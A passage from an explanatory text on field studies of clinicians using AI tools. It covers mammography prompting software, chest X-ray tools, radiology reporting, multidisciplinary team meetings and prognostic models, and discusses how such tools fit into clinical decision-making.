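Although the average barely changed, 220 decisions improved and 202 got worse. Some of these changes would have happened without the software, because radiologists don't always agree with themselves when they read a case twice. But whether a decision improved or got worse depended on whether the software was right, and that pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.027).

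The software also tended to fail on the cancers that readers found hard. Using it made cancers that most readers could find on their own easier to detect, but made those that more than about 60% of readers missed harder to detect. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning such software to catch the cancers that readers miss, which might help more than improving its overall accuracy.

### Accounting for each prompt

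The statistics couldn't show how readers arrived at these decisions. Ethnographers on the project watched the readers for about a month in total, in the trial and in everyday screening, and reviewed video of the sessions. They asked readers to think aloud, then went back over the difficult cases with them.

Radiologists wanted to know what a prompt, the software's mark on an image, meant. Sometimes they gave up, and one account amounted to "I don't know why it's prompted that". More often they worked out what the software had probably reacted to, such as overlapping shadows, and then what the feature actually was. *'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) treats this as repair, the process of resolving misunderstandings in conversation. In conversation both people can make repairs, but here the radiologist had to make them all.

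Over time the readers built up what the researchers called a "biography" of the software, an informal history of what it would and wouldn't mark. The remark that it often marked artefacts along the edge of the film came from this history. Readers would say they had expected a particular prompt, and some had judged the feature harmless before they saw the mark. *Healthcare technologies and professional vision*, which also describes an observational evaluation of a detection tool in mammography, discusses trust in general terms as users' perception of how dependable the tool's evidence is. The biography is a concrete example of how such a perception forms.

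The biography that readers built of the software was a reasonable response. They understood how X-rays pass through a breast, so they could explain a shadow, but they had no comparable knowledge of the software and could only generalise from the prompts they remembered. Procter and colleagues conclude that the biography was therefore likely to be partial and inaccurate. The trial data support this conclusion, since some of the prompts that readers dismissed as false were correct. Procter and colleagues later proposed keeping a shared record of each case in place of individual memories.

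Under the trial instructions, readers were to treat a prompt only as a cue to look, and to decide for themselves whether the feature mattered. In practice, some used prompts as evidence. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that she would probably recall the woman because of it. Readers liked the software's consistency and said it drew their attention to subtle signs, but they complained that it marked too much and missed obvious features.

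### Reassurance from an unmarked image

Most mammograms in the trial had prompts, so a mammogram without any stood out. The ethnographers saw readers use the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall a woman. Alberdi and colleagues then ran an experiment that happened to show the harm this could do.

The researchers gave 20 readers from the trial a new set of 60 cases, always with the software's output. Thirty were cancers, and the software had failed on 20 of those, including nine on which it had placed no mark. The readers found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were too hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the software. The researchers then left out six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the remaining 24, readers with the software found 61% and readers without it found 73%.

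The experiment compares two groups of readers. The groups had similar experience, but comparing each reader with and without the software would have been a stronger design. The researchers also chose cases on which the software did badly, so the result shows that missing marks can mislead experts, but not how often this would happen in a screening centre.

Alberdi and colleagues think the missing prompts made readers revise their opinion of ambiguous features they had already noticed. They couldn't rule out that readers looked less carefully, though they found no evidence of it. They also argue that ignoring a missing prompt may be impossible, and may not be sensible, since cases without prompts were usually normal. They suggest, among other things, occasionally including a fictitious case with a wrong output to remind readers of the kinds of mistakes the software made.

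This is the section's strongest evidence for combining observation with statistics. A trial alone would have shown no effect, and without statistics observers could not have shown that the reassurance led to missed cancers.

### Why it could not replace the first reader

The two main accounts of the software disagree about its purpose. Alberdi and colleagues describe it as an aid that helps a reader notice things, while Procter and colleagues describe it as a replacement for the first reader. Both could be true if a programme planned to replace two radiologists with one who had prompts. The British programme never adopted the software.

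Procter and colleagues objected that the prompts could add work. A first reader discards harmless features before writing a comment, and the second reader can rely on that because both know what counts as relevant. But the software gave every marked area the same status, so the remaining radiologist had to sort the marks as well as read the mammogram. The radiologist also had to explain any disagreement with a prompt.

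Procter and colleagues argue that even software with few false prompts would need explaining, because its performance can vary with the type of feature, between hospitals and over time. They add that people in hospitals have to keep demonstrating that they can be trusted. Even if a system were as accurate as a radiologist, a radiologist would still have to justify its output to others.

The last answer is the most convincing. The first is a good argument for monitoring a system, but monitoring doesn't require giving explanations to the person reading the image. The argument about extra work depends heavily on the number of false prompts, so it is weaker when a system marks very little, as the more accurate systems in recent screening trials can.

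The trial conditions also limit the evidence. Readers worked alone, saw far more cancers than usual, and lacked the earlier mammograms, medical records and discussions that they use in practice. Hartswood and colleagues think that clinical trials are a poor way to evaluate this kind of software because they leave out collaboration. Alberdi and colleagues are more moderate, and use fieldwork to judge which of a trial's findings are likely to hold outside it.

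### Chest X-rays in Denmark and Kenya

Detection software spread in mammography without clear evidence that patients benefited. In *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) mention this as one reason to ask radiologists what help they need before building a model. They spent 67 hours with 18 radiologists and four radiographers at four sites in Denmark and five in Kenya, as part of a project to develop AI for chest X-rays.

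The researchers found that specialised hospitals in Kenya and Denmark worked much like each other, and less like small clinics in their own countries. They had expected large differences between the countries because Kenya has about 265,000 people per radiologist and Denmark about 12,000. Everywhere, radiologists selected an X-ray from a list, interpreted it and reported on it. Simple cases took between 30 seconds and five minutes, and complex ones up to 15 minutes.

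Radiologists relied heavily on information outside the image. They often wouldn't report on an X-ray without the referral, the ordering doctor's note explaining why it was needed. One said that without it he might miss a fracture because he wouldn't know the patient had been injured. Earlier X-rays were valuable because a shadow that hasn't changed in five years is unlikely to be cancer. The rest of the medical record was in a separate system that took time to open, so radiologists consulted it only in the most complex cases.

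When an image was still unclear, radiologists asked each other. At one Danish hospital, a radiologist messaged a colleague through the image system and then walked over to her desk to look at the X-ray with her. A Kenyan radiologist who worked alone consulted a friend in the United States.

The reports varied with who would receive them. A radiologist in Nairobi gave more guidance to remote clinics, where nurses and clinical officers look after patients without a doctor. He said that if he simply wrote "pneumonia", they would prescribe antibiotics whether or not the child had symptoms. So he listed things for them to check.

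During the observations the researchers asked radiologists how AI could help them at that moment, and grouped the answers into five uses.

| Difficulty | Proposed use of AI | Condition the radiologists attached |
|---|---|---|
| More X-rays than they can report in a day | Separate apparently normal X-rays, for junior staff to check, from abnormal ones for senior staff | Only to clear a backlog, because juniors need abnormal cases to learn from |
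| No quick way to see which X-ray is most pressing | Detect emergencies such as a collapsed lung and alert the radiologist | What counts as an emergency depends on the hospital and the patient |
| Ambiguous or subtle findings | Give a second opinion or point out something easily missed | Little use for findings the radiologist can see at a glance |
| Measuring features and fetching old images | Measure the heart, and track a finding across earlier X-rays | The radiologist interprets the changes |
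| Mistakes and omissions in reports | Compare the finished report with the image | It stays out of the way until the report is written |

Only the third wish resembles the prompting software used in the trial. The others came from parts of the job that an accuracy test doesn't measure, which is a good reason to do this kind of fieldwork. The study did not test any of the wishes. It concentrated on radiologists, so the doctors who receive their reports did not contribute to the list. The visits ended in February 2023, and nobody proposed using a language model to draft reports, though someone surely would if asked now.

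The mammography experiment raises a concern about the first proposal in particular. A junior radiologist who opens a list that software has already labelled normal is in much the same position as the readers who saw a mammogram without prompts. The fifth proposal avoids this problem because the radiologist commits to an opinion before seeing any output.

### Reading with deep-learning tools

Between 2019 and 2020, fieldworkers in France watched radiologists use two tools much newer than the ones in the British trial (Anichini, Natali and Cabitza, 2024, "Invisible to Machines", *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*). One, trained on 2.5 million images, labelled chest X-rays as normal or abnormal and named any abnormality. The other gave each mammogram a score from 0 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer.

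The researchers spent about 20 hours with three trainee radiologists as they used the chest tool. They interviewed five users of the mammography tool by video because of the pandemic, so those findings are based on what radiologists said they did rather than on observation.

The chest tool labelled one X-ray as tuberculosis because of cavities in the lungs. A trainee agreed that tuberculosis can cause cavities but ruled it out because the emergency doctor's notes said that the patient had been in hospital with pneumonia. On another X-ray the lungs were enormous, which can be a sign of emphysema or of a tall, thin patient. The trainee checked the notes before deciding that it was harmless. The tool had also called this image normal, but without the information that the trainee thought necessary.

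Scars from breast surgery caused the mammography tool more trouble. It often scored them 9 or 10, and the radiologists had to overrule it each time. This happened constantly, because many women who have had breast cancer come back for monitoring. The tool's standard for a normal breast came from its training images and apparently did not account well for surgery. Radiologists in the British trial dismissed false marks using their knowledge of film, but here they needed to know the patient's history, which the tool did not have.

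Radiologists also left things out of their reports on purpose. One saw no reason to mention an old calcification in a 75-year-old's lungs, because it would change nothing. Another omitted tiny nodules that he thought harmless, in case they alarmed the doctor into ordering unnecessary tests. In the Kenyan study, a radiologist did the reverse and mentioned harmless findings so that the doctor wouldn't think he had missed them. All three tailored the report to its reader, and a developer could easily misread either practice. A model trained on such reports would learn that the calcification wasn't there, and software that compared reports with images, as the Danish and Kenyan radiologists wanted, would flag every deliberate omission as a mistake.

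The reassurance effect turned up again. One breast radiologist said that when she noticed a slight asymmetry and the tool hadn't marked it, she felt able to skip the extra image she would otherwise have taken. Another was reassured when the tool didn't mark something she already thought looked benign. Anichini and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the work, in which a radiologist may be uneasy about an image without being able to say why, and a machine's score seems more objective than a hunch. They didn't measure whether these decisions were right, and interviews can't show whether skipping an extra image spared a woman needless worry or delayed a diagnosis.

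### Dictating the report and passing it on

After interpreting an image, the radiologist has to turn the interpretation into text and get it to somebody who will act on it. In *It Works Better When I Do That*, Clark, Owen and colleagues (2023) watched five radiologists and six radiographers with reporting duties do this for 35 hours in British hospitals.

Each reporter had three screens and a handheld microphone, and speech recognition software turned the dictation into text. Reporters could look at the scan while they spoke, but they kept looking away to check the text. In one session the software repeatedly wrote "in changed" for "unchanged", which could give a doctor the opposite of the intended message. The microphone could beep when the reporter pressed the record button, but it made the same sound for starting and stopping, so one radiologist still had to look at the screen to know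 whether it was recording.

Eight of the 11 spoke to the microphone in a quiet monotone and switched back to their normal voice when the phone rang. One said that "it just works better when I do that". No one had taught them this, and two colleagues who used their ordinary voices, one of them with loud music in his headphones, seemed to manage fine. The habit resembles the biography of the prompting software, because in both cases users who couldn't see how the system worked settled on a theory that fit their own experience.

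Colleagues frequently interrupted the work with phone calls, messages and visits. In one session, the researchers counted more than 20 interruptions that stopped a radiographer from reporting. After most interruptions, reporters reread what they had dictated and went back to the patient's notes before continuing. They felt obliged to answer the phone quickly because they couldn't tell whether a call was urgent until they picked up.

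Sending the report could be as difficult as writing it. One radiologist found something that needed action and tried to ring the doctor who had ordered the scan. He waited about five minutes for the switchboard, which couldn't connect him, then searched for the number online and left a voicemail. This took more than ten minutes, during which he read no scans. *Investigations Of Device Use In Radiology Departments* (Clark, 2025) indicates the pressure behind such delays. Hospitals in England carried out 48.5 million imaging tests in a year, and Wales has 31% fewer radiologists per head than the rest of the UK.

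Clark and colleagues recommend more standard ways of writing and communicating reports. This is easy to accept for the delivery of urgent findings, but standardizing the content needs care because the French and Kenyan radiologists varied their reports for good reasons. A standard layout with the conclusion in a fixed place would help doctors who skip to the end, while leaving radiologists free to decide what to write.

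### What readers need from a new participant

The needs below apply to a new colleague as well as to software, though a trained colleague will meet several of them without being asked.

- **Grounds that another reader can check.** The first reader's "new" sent the second reader to the earlier mammogram. A bare prompt left the radiologist to guess what had caused it.
- **The chance to look first.** The French chest tool showed its verdict in red or green as soon as the X-ray opened. Some trainees looked away and closed the window, because once they knew that something was abnormal they would start hunting for it.
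- **Knowledge of the patient, or a clear sign that it is missing.** Radiologists could overrule a high score for a scar because they knew about the operation.
- **A known meaning for silence.** Readers treated an unmarked mammogram as probably normal, and in the follow-up experiment they missed cancers that the software had not marked.
- **A track record based on confirmed results.** Readers who relied on memory dismissed some prompts that were correct.
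- **Warnings that stay rare enough to mean something.** The image system at one large Kenyan hospital marked every examination as urgent, so the radiologists ignored the label.
- **Help that suits the reader's experience.** Most radiologists in the Danish and Kenyan study wanted software to detect a collapsed lung. A specialist who read X-rays taken after surgery saw collapsed lungs regularly, could spot them easily, and had little use for it.
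- **Respect for deliberate omissions.** A radiologist who leaves a harmless nodule out of a report has made a decision, and a checker should allow the radiologist to confirm it once and move on.
- **Interruptions that show how urgent they are.** The reporters in the British study had to stop work to find out whether a call mattered.
- **A route to the person who must act.** The radiologist who spent ten minutes on the phone had already found the problem. Software that found it faster would still have left him waiting for the switchboard.

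## How multidisciplinary team meetings reach decisions

At a multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting, the radiologist can usually discuss a scan in person with the doctor who ordered it. The pathologist, nurses and administrative staff also attend, and any of them can question the finding before anyone acts on it. Procter and colleagues observed these meetings in a breast cancer unit, where the team met before and after a patient's surgery.

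### One patient's turn

The meetings took place at the start of the day, before patients came to the clinic. The clinicians discussed patients in the order of their appointments, using printed lists from administrative staff, so a difficult case could come up at any point.

For each patient, the clinician responsible briefly described how the problem began, what had happened since and the current situation. The radiologist spoke next. Relevant images appeared on a screen as the discussion reached them, and the clinicians and nurses noted the details.

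The pathologist then summarised the report on the biopsy or the tissue removed in surgery, including the measurements, while the clinician, nurses and administrative staff took notes. Afterwards the pathologist handed the printed report to the clinician, who copied more details from it and put it in the patient's file.

The clinician then settled the next step, sometimes by simply proposing it and sometimes after a short or long discussion. The clinician wrote the decision on the MDT record form, the administrative staff wrote it on their own copies of that form, and the nurses wrote it on a nursing assessment form.

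The order of the reports matters because each one affects how the team interprets the next. A benign biopsy largely settles the diagnosis if the radiologist has described a smooth, harmless-looking lump, but if the lump looked ragged, the same result suggests that the needle may have missed the tumour. Software that gave a recommendation before the radiologist spoke would change how the team interpreted both reports.

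### Who may speak, and about what

People could also speak outside their turn, but they needed a reason that the others would recognise.

| Role | Main turn | Other reasons to speak | Writes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible clinician | Gives the history and proposes or settles the next step | To ask for clarification or more information | MDT record form |
| Radiologist | Reports on the images | To explain or expand on technical findings | Not described |
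| Pathologist | Reports on the tissue | To explain or expand on technical findings | Not described |
| Nurse | None | To add or clarify details about the patient's life | Nursing assessment form |
| Administrative staff | None | To add to nurses' comments, clarify the record or correct errors | Their own copies of the record form |

The clinicians debated unusual results and asked anyone present who might know something relevant. People also questioned decisions that departed from the team's usual way of handling that kind of case, so a clinician had to explain an unusual proposal, but the team could accept the usual treatment without discussion.

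A nurse can't read a mammogram as well as a radiologist, which makes the radiologist's interpretation harder to challenge. But Procter and colleagues point out that people who attend the same meeting week after week learn what a competent report looks like. If a pathologist left out something that pathologists always mention, they could notice and ask about it. The team would have no such experience with a new AI system, so at first nobody would know what its normal output looked like.

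Procter and colleagues discuss people's right to speak more than their willingness to do so. In the heart-failure teams described below, some staff had stopped trying to disagree with senior doctors.

### The screens and the forms

The room had two screens on one wall. Depending on the conversation, they showed the list of patients, the radiology record with scanned documents, scans, biopsy images, survival curves, sketches or letters from GPs. When someone mentioned a finding, the image appeared and people pointed at it while they talked. When an earlier event was relevant to the choice of treatment, everyone could look at the same record on the screen.

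The MDT record form has an administrative section, spaces for the radiology and pathology findings, and a space for the decision. The clinician filled it in during the discussion and altered details as colleagues checked or expanded on them. The team could refer to the half-completed form while they were still deciding. The clinician entered the decision as the discussion ended, while everyone who had contributed was still in the room.

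Procter and colleagues reject the view that teams present facts, make a decision and then record it. Writing the form is one of the ways the team establishes what it has decided. Other competent staff later rely on the form as the record of that decision. If software wrote the record after the meeting, the clinician would be free to look up and listen, but the team would lose the chance to correct the record together.

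*Shared Decision Making Needs a Communication Record* (Kane, Toussaint and Luz, 2013) examined the development of a shared display on which a team could enter data and validate it as they talked. However, *On Record Keeping at Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (Kane and Luz, 2011) reported that team members worried about the extra time it takes to gather data during the meeting.

### The Nottingham Prognostic Index

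One item the breast team discussed was already a machine-friendly prediction. The Nottingham Prognostic Index (NPI) estimates the outlook for a patient after surgery for breast cancer. Researchers in Nottingham developed it in the early 1980s, and a clinician can work it out by hand from three findings in the pathology report:

NPI = (0.2 × *S*) + *N* + *G*

*S* is the diameter of the tumour in centimetres. *N* is 1 if no lymph nodes contain cancer, 2 if one to three do, and 3 if four or more do. *G* is the tumour's grade, from 1 to 3, which reflects how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. Clinicians commonly take a score of up to 3.4 to mean a good outlook, a score above 3.4 and up to 5.4 a moderate one, and anything higher a poor one.

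Suppose a patient has a 2.5 cm tumour of grade 2, with cancer in two lymph nodes. Her score is 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5, which is moderate. If someone questions the grade and the pathologist changes it to 3, the score rises to 5.5, which is poor. If someone instead finds that the tumour measured 3 cm, the score rises only to 4.6 and stays moderate. Anyone who knows the formula can see that a doubt about the grade matters more here than a doubt about the size.

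Decisions depended on both the NPI and the findings used to calculate it. Procter and colleagues list tumour size, lymph nodes and the NPI among the factors, together with the type of tumour, its margin and any invasion of blood vessels. The team's screens also showed survival curves based on the NPI.

The fieldwork was meant to help design a successor, NPI+, which predicts outcomes using a naive Bayesian classifier, a statistical method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The developers wanted a tool that people could use during MDT meetings, so the fieldworkers studied what information the team relied on, when and how people displayed it, and how they justified decisions to each other.

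Their description of the meetings suggests that teams would find NPI+ harder to question than NPI. A team can check an NPI score in a few seconds, but nobody can work out the NPI+ classifier's prediction in their head. Unless the display shows how much each finding contributed, a clinician who doubts the prediction has nothing specific to ask the pathologist about.

### Work before and after the meeting

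Over ten years, Kane and colleagues followed eight multidisciplinary teams, which covered respiratory, head and neck, urological, gynaecological, gastrointestinal, lymphoma, breast and skin conditions. The researchers divided the teams' work into three stages. Before the meeting, specialists in different departments prepare their own material, mostly at the same time. At the meeting, they present it to each other. Afterwards, staff carry out what the team has decided.

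An earlier study shows how much work the first stage takes. Kane, Luz and colleagues (2007), in *Multidisciplinary team meetings and their impact on workflow in radiology and pathology*, recorded all 81 clinical meetings involving radiologists or pathologists at St James's Hospital in Dublin in November 2005. Staff discussed more than 900 patients at these meetings. For each hour of meeting, pathologists spent an average of 2.4 hours preparing and radiologists spent two. These figures are estimates, because senior staff reported their own preparation time.

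Preparation began when staff circulated a list of patients. Four coordinators found the images and slides. In a sample of the meetings, 47% of the images and 19% of the pathology samples came from other hospitals, and radiologists rarely had the full set of outside images. A radiologist or pathologist, typically not the one who had made the original diagnosis, then reviewed everything again. If the two disagreed, the department discussed the case and could issue an amended report before the meeting.

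An observer who attends only the meeting would miss this second check. Hospitals that automated case preparation might also lose it without noticing, because the slides would look the same in the meeting. The process also depends on timing, and the hospital cancelled one meeting because the list went out too late for people to prepare.

The weekly breast meeting lasted an hour and covered an average of 14 patients, or just over four minutes each. Some hospitals now try to shorten the list. According to GM Cancer's *Latest news from the MDT Reform programme*, one clinician or a small group can review the cases beforehand and decide which need full discussion, which are not ready and which can follow a standard treatment pathway. A fieldworker who studies only the meetings will therefore miss some decisions and see a harder mix of cases than the clinic does.

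The third stage has received the least support. In the study of eight teams, Kane and colleagues note that teams struggle to learn how their decisions affected patients. Without that information, even a team confident that it followed a proper process cannot be confident that it chose the right treatment.

The written record doesn't show much about whether a team hesitated. One complete report in that study read "36yrs. Core Rt breast FA 2.5cms. Path FA B2. Concordant. Reassure & DC". In other words, a 36-year-old had a needle biopsy of a 2.5 cm lump in her right breast. The pathologist confirmed it was a fibroadenoma, which is harmless, and this matched the other findings, so the team would reassure and discharge her. A colleague can follow the report easily, but nobody could tell from it whether the team had hesitated.

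One team tried a more detailed electronic form with tabs, tables and tick-boxes, but the person entering the data eventually ignored the boxes and typed free text. Kane and colleagues attribute this partly to lack of time, and suspect that forms designed for completeness can also overload the people who fill them in. Developers who want structured data from these meetings should probably expect the same.

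### Predictions in the corner of a slide

*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) presents a tool designed to show clinicians how a patient is likely to fare with a ventricular assist device, a pump that surgeons implant to take over part of the heart's work. For many people with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, the pump is the only chance of living longer, but many die soon after the operation.

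Earlier fieldwork at three hospitals had shown why clinicians would be unlikely to use an ordinary decision-support program. They thought most cases were straightforward and saw no need for help. They made decisions on ward rounds, in corridors and at meetings, rarely in front of a computer. The cardiologists and surgeons made the decisions, while the people who used the computers were mainly nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators, whom Yang and colleagues call mid-level clinicians.

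The weekly meeting avoided several of these difficulties. Most of the people involved in the decision attended, and they already used a computer there. US rules also require implant centres to take a multidisciplinary approach, so other centres were likely to hold similar meetings. Yang and colleagues chose slides because staff had to prepare material for the meeting anyway. Their software would fill in each patient's slide from the electronic record, which gave staff a reason to use it even if they had no interest in predictions.

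The prediction appeared as a small line chart in the top right corner, showing the patient's chance of survival and the most likely causes of death. People could ignore it when it matched the team's opinion, but everyone would see when it didn't. Yang and colleagues hoped this would encourage senior doctors to explain their reasoning and let junior staff disagree by pointing to the chart rather than by claiming to know better. They took the word "unremarkable" from earlier work by Peter Tolmie, one of Procter's co-authors, on technology that fits so well into household routines that people hardly notice it.

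Yang and colleagues couldn't test these hopes with real decisions. None of the hospitals would let them show predictions for current patients, and one wouldn't let them observe its meeting. At the other two, a physician presented an invented case with the chart on the slide. Each time, a long, awkward silence followed. Clinicians explained that they could not judge a patient from data without having met the person. Yang and colleagues concluded that clinicians would probably see the prediction, but could not tell whether it would slow down a doubtful decision.

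The layout of the rooms also affected who could have used a projected chart. At one hospital, people sat by rank along a table with 40 seats, and only those near the head joined the discussion. Most people couldn't read the projector screen from where they sat and used thick printouts instead. A chart meant to support the social workers would have been illegible from their end of the table.

### How clinicians read the predictions

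Yang and colleagues also interviewed nine senior doctors and eight mid-level clinicians at the three hospitals. Nobody objected to having the tool's output in the meeting. One senior doctor said the tool would draw on thousands of cases, whereas "I'm looking at 100 and overweighting the last three I saw". But the interviews revealed several misunderstandings that a measure of accuracy would not have detected.

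Some clinicians took the survival estimate to mean that the pump would be futile, while others took the same estimate to mean that the patient needed it immediately. The slide gave a life expectancy of 21 days if the surgeons implanted the pump "now", but they would rarely operate on the day of the meeting. One clinician asked whether the team could wait.

Clinicians also wanted to know which factors had driven the prediction, so that they could treat them and improve the patient's chances. The software could not support that use, because a factor can help predict an outcome without causing it. When Yang and colleagues explained this, clinicians agreed that it was important, but many assumed that a good model would already show only causes. A list of "most important factors" could therefore lead a team to treat a factor that has no effect on the outcome.

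Some clinicians were uneasy about predictions for individuals. A cardiologist who helped with the design suggested presenting each prediction as what had happened to 100 similar patients. The team could then discuss how the patient being discussed differed from those 100, a kind of argument these meetings handle well.

One hospital had already used a statistical model in its meetings, and that experience is better evidence than the reaction to the prototype. Cardiologists had chosen a model supported by five randomised trials. A nurse practitioner typed in each patient's data, and the team saw the result during the discussion. The team stopped using the model after a year because two journal articles had reported that it was badly miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match what happened to patients. One clinician complained that it took a lot of typing to produce a number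 that was not very helpful.

Published evidence led the team both to adopt the model and to drop it. A local record of predictions and outcomes would have let the team check whether the model worked for its own patients. Several physicians wanted this kind of local validation in addition to national studies.

Factors outside the patient's data also influenced the decision. Surgeons described a rating that compares the number of their patients who die with the number expected. After several poor results, a surgeon might avoid another high-risk patient until the rating recovered. Some mid-level clinicians thought that cardiologists had incentives to implant more pumps, and felt that they themselves were often the only ones speaking for patients who might be better off without one. They found it hard to argue this because nobody could be sure what would happen, and some had gradually withdrawn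 from the decisions.

These staff liked the idea of the slides mainly because the slides would show everyone their concerns. A nurse practitioner said that at present "It's just me saying: 'This, this and this'". The staff also wanted some control over what the slides contained, but they might not get it. At one hospital, coordinators had built a dashboard to track patients' tests, but the senior doctors decided what it could show, even though they rarely used it.

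### What oncologists say tumour boards are for

The heart teams often made decisions outside the meeting, but cancer teams may have less freedom to do so. *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology* (Verma, Mlynar and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven physicians at Lausanne University Hospital who used medical imaging and AI in their work. One physician said that the tumour board had to consider every new diagnosis, recurrence and change of treatment. Another said that in some countries insurers would not pay for treatment without a report of the board's decision.

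The physicians also gave medical reasons for having a board. One radiation oncologist said that surgeons always want to operate and his own specialty always wants to irradiate. He admitted that after 25 years he could exaggerate too, and said the board kept him to standard treatments. Others valued the board because it helped them learn from other specialties and saved patients from going back and forth between departments.

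Each specialist arrived with an analysis of the patient, as a report or a set of images, and an assistant took minutes. AI played very little part. The physicians used advanced statistical software in their research, but for patients they relied mostly on their own eyes and simple measurements. A radiologist explained that hospital directors and health agencies expect patients to receive the same care everywhere, so she couldn't base a diagnosis on technology that existed in only a few places.

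The physician who led the hospital's programme for personalised cancer treatment was bringing AI researchers into the board as an additional specialty. This may work better than adding a chart to a slide. Yang and colleagues needed a long time to explain their model to clinicians, and even longer with those who understood statistics well. A researcher in the room can answer the questions people ask and notice when an answer hasn't helped.

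Verma and colleagues planned to observe the physicians at work, but the pandemic prevented it. Their account of the boards therefore relies on what they were told by seven imaging or cancer specialists, all of whom also did research. A surgeon, a nurse or a pathologist might have described the meetings differently.

### Comparing a language model with the board

Kane and colleagues proposed several uses for machine learning in these meetings, including selecting relevant text and images from a patient's record, finding current guidelines and retrieving similar cases. Language models can now attempt much of this and can also recommend treatments. Researchers often test these recommendations by giving a model written case summaries and counting how often it agrees with the board's decisions.

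Comparing a model's suggestions with a board's decisions can catch a model that makes dangerous suggestions, and is worth doing before anyone uses it. But this test treats the board's decision as the correct answer, although boards seldom find out how their decisions turned out. It also starts from a summary somebody has already prepared, so the model doesn't have to find the right scan or notice that two reports conflict, which is much of the work.

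A high rate of agreement may also come mainly from easy cases. The heart-failure clinicians wanted help only with the few patients they might be wrong about, where a useful tool would sometimes disagree with them. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish a helpful disagreement from a mistake. Even on easy cases, the clinicians and a language model may be less comparable than they seem, because the clinicians refused to judge a patient from data alone, while a model will normally do so.

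A field study would follow the model's output through the meeting and into the final record. If the model prepares the case, the researcher needs to see whether anyone still checks the original slides and scans. If it writes a summary, the researcher can note what the clinician reads out, corrects or leaves out. If it recommends treatment, the researcher should note when the recommendation appears, who mentions it first and whether anyone changes their mind. The researcher should also compare the final record with the discussion, since a recommendation may influence a decision without appearing in the notes.

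### Fitting a new contribution into the meeting

The first difficulty is when the AI system should give its output. In the breast meetings, the pathologist's findings came after the radiologist's, so a system that used both could not give a complete output until the pathologist had finished. By then the clinician might already be proposing a treatment. The clinician could ask for the output at that point, as they would ask a colleague. Yang and colleagues instead chose to display it throughout the meeting, which takes no extra time but may influence people before they have heard the evidence.

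Because team members have different expertise, an explanation that suits the radiologist may mean little to the nurse, who may be the only one who knows that the patient lives alone and can't travel for daily treatment. Procter and colleagues ask whether the clinician presenting the case should adapt the system's explanation for the others, or whether designers should build this into the display. Leaving the adaptation to the clinician is more realistic, because they can see who looks puzzled. But the clinician then has to understand the output well enough to explain it in a meeting that allows about four minutes per patient.

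The screens already show scans and records that people point to as they talk. If AI output replaces a mammogram while the radiologist is describing it, people will lose track of the discussion. Putting the output on a clinician's own laptop would avoid this, but then nobody else could see or challenge it. The output would need to appear on the shared screen alongside the finding it concerns, in text large enough to read from the far end of the table.

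Finally, when a patient's cancer returns, the team may reopen the earlier decision and ask why they made it. They would learn almost nothing from a note such as "AI agrees", especially if the hospital had since updated the software. The record would need to include what the system had shown that day, which findings it had used and why the team had followed or rejected it. The breast team's forms already had a place for the pathologist's figures beside the decision, and clinicians corrected those figures during the discussion. An AI output could be recorded and corrected in the same way.

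## Finding the points where AI would enter the work

A week of notes from a reading room or a team meeting contains far more decisions than the people there would list if asked. A decision point is a step in the work where someone chooses between courses of action using the information available at the time. Recalling a woman for more tests is a decision point, and so is looking for an earlier mammogram or holding a patient over for a week because the slides haven't arrived. An AI system would enter at one or two of these points. The choice of point largely determines what data the system needs, whom it interrupts and the consequences of its mistakes, so it's worth choosing the point before anyone trains a model.

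### Drawing the map

The researcher first marks every moment in the notes when somebody could have done something else. There will be too many to put on a map. Wilson and colleagues, who studied the critical care dispatch desk in Wales, reduced theirs to three by keeping only the points at which the decision-maker had new information. The same rule works elsewhere. If nobody learned anything between two choices, the researcher maps them as one.

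The points then go on a map in order, joined by arrows. Some arrows should run backwards, because a case dismissed at ten o'clock may return at eleven with a new test result. The map should also include choices about attention, because at a busy desk someone has to decide to look at the list before they can decide anything about the cases on it.

For each point, the researcher answers seven questions from the notes:

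1. Who makes the choice in practice, whoever signs for it?
2. What information exists at that moment, and in which system or on what paper?
3. How many cases pass through in a day?
4. How much time does each case get, and how far does that shrink when people are busy?
5. What do people know that no system holds?
6. Who has to hear about the decision, and how do they hear?
7. What does a mistake cost in each direction, and who bears the cost?

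When the notes don't contain an answer, "not seen" is a better entry than a guess, because the researcher then knows what to watch for on the next visit.

Time should have two entries, one for the period before an AI output would appear and one for the period after it. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 emergency clinicians in the United States, cites studies in which people relied more on an AI suggestion if they had little time to look at the case first, and were better at judging it if they had enough time afterwards. A point where staff would see the output first and have to act at once is therefore a poor place to introduce AI, even if the model is accurate.

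The harm from a mistake depends on what happens next, which is easy to overlook when the decision seems to be about reading an image. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) examines the chest X-rays that hospital staff use to check whether a feeding tube has reached the stomach. Up to 3% of tubes end up in the airways, and up to 40% of those cause complications, which amounts to up to 12 patients for every 1,000 tubes. The tube itself can cause a collapsed lung. The rest of the harm comes from feeding through a misplaced tube, which can send liquid into the lungs, so it depends on the decision to start feeding. In an experiment cited in the paper, five clinicians judged 335 X-rays, and their decisions about feeding were 69% accurate without AI and 78% accurate with it.

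The same model could warn the radiologist who reports the image or the person at the bedside who is about to start the feed. A bedside warning comes in time, but it reaches someone with less training in reading X-rays. Thieme and colleagues interviewed 15 clinical staff and concluded that choosing the stage of the work, the user and the design involves trade-offs like this. They propose mapping the factors systematically to compare benefit, risk and feasibility.

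No formula can compare the points where AI could enter the work. A point looks promising if the information is already in one system, many cases pass through it, little depends on unrecorded knowledge, and a wrong suggestion would waste seconds rather than harm someone. The options should also include improving the step without AI and leaving it unchanged. Otherwise, the people who commissioned the study will learn which AI system to build but not whether they need one.

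### What the official process leaves out

A map of the work drawn from meetings and documents can be wrong even when it looks complete. The Canadian hospital that Bhardwaj and Faraj studied wanted an AI system to reduce "wasted" operating-room time. The system would predict how long each operation would take, identify those likely to overrun and put patients in order using priority rules.

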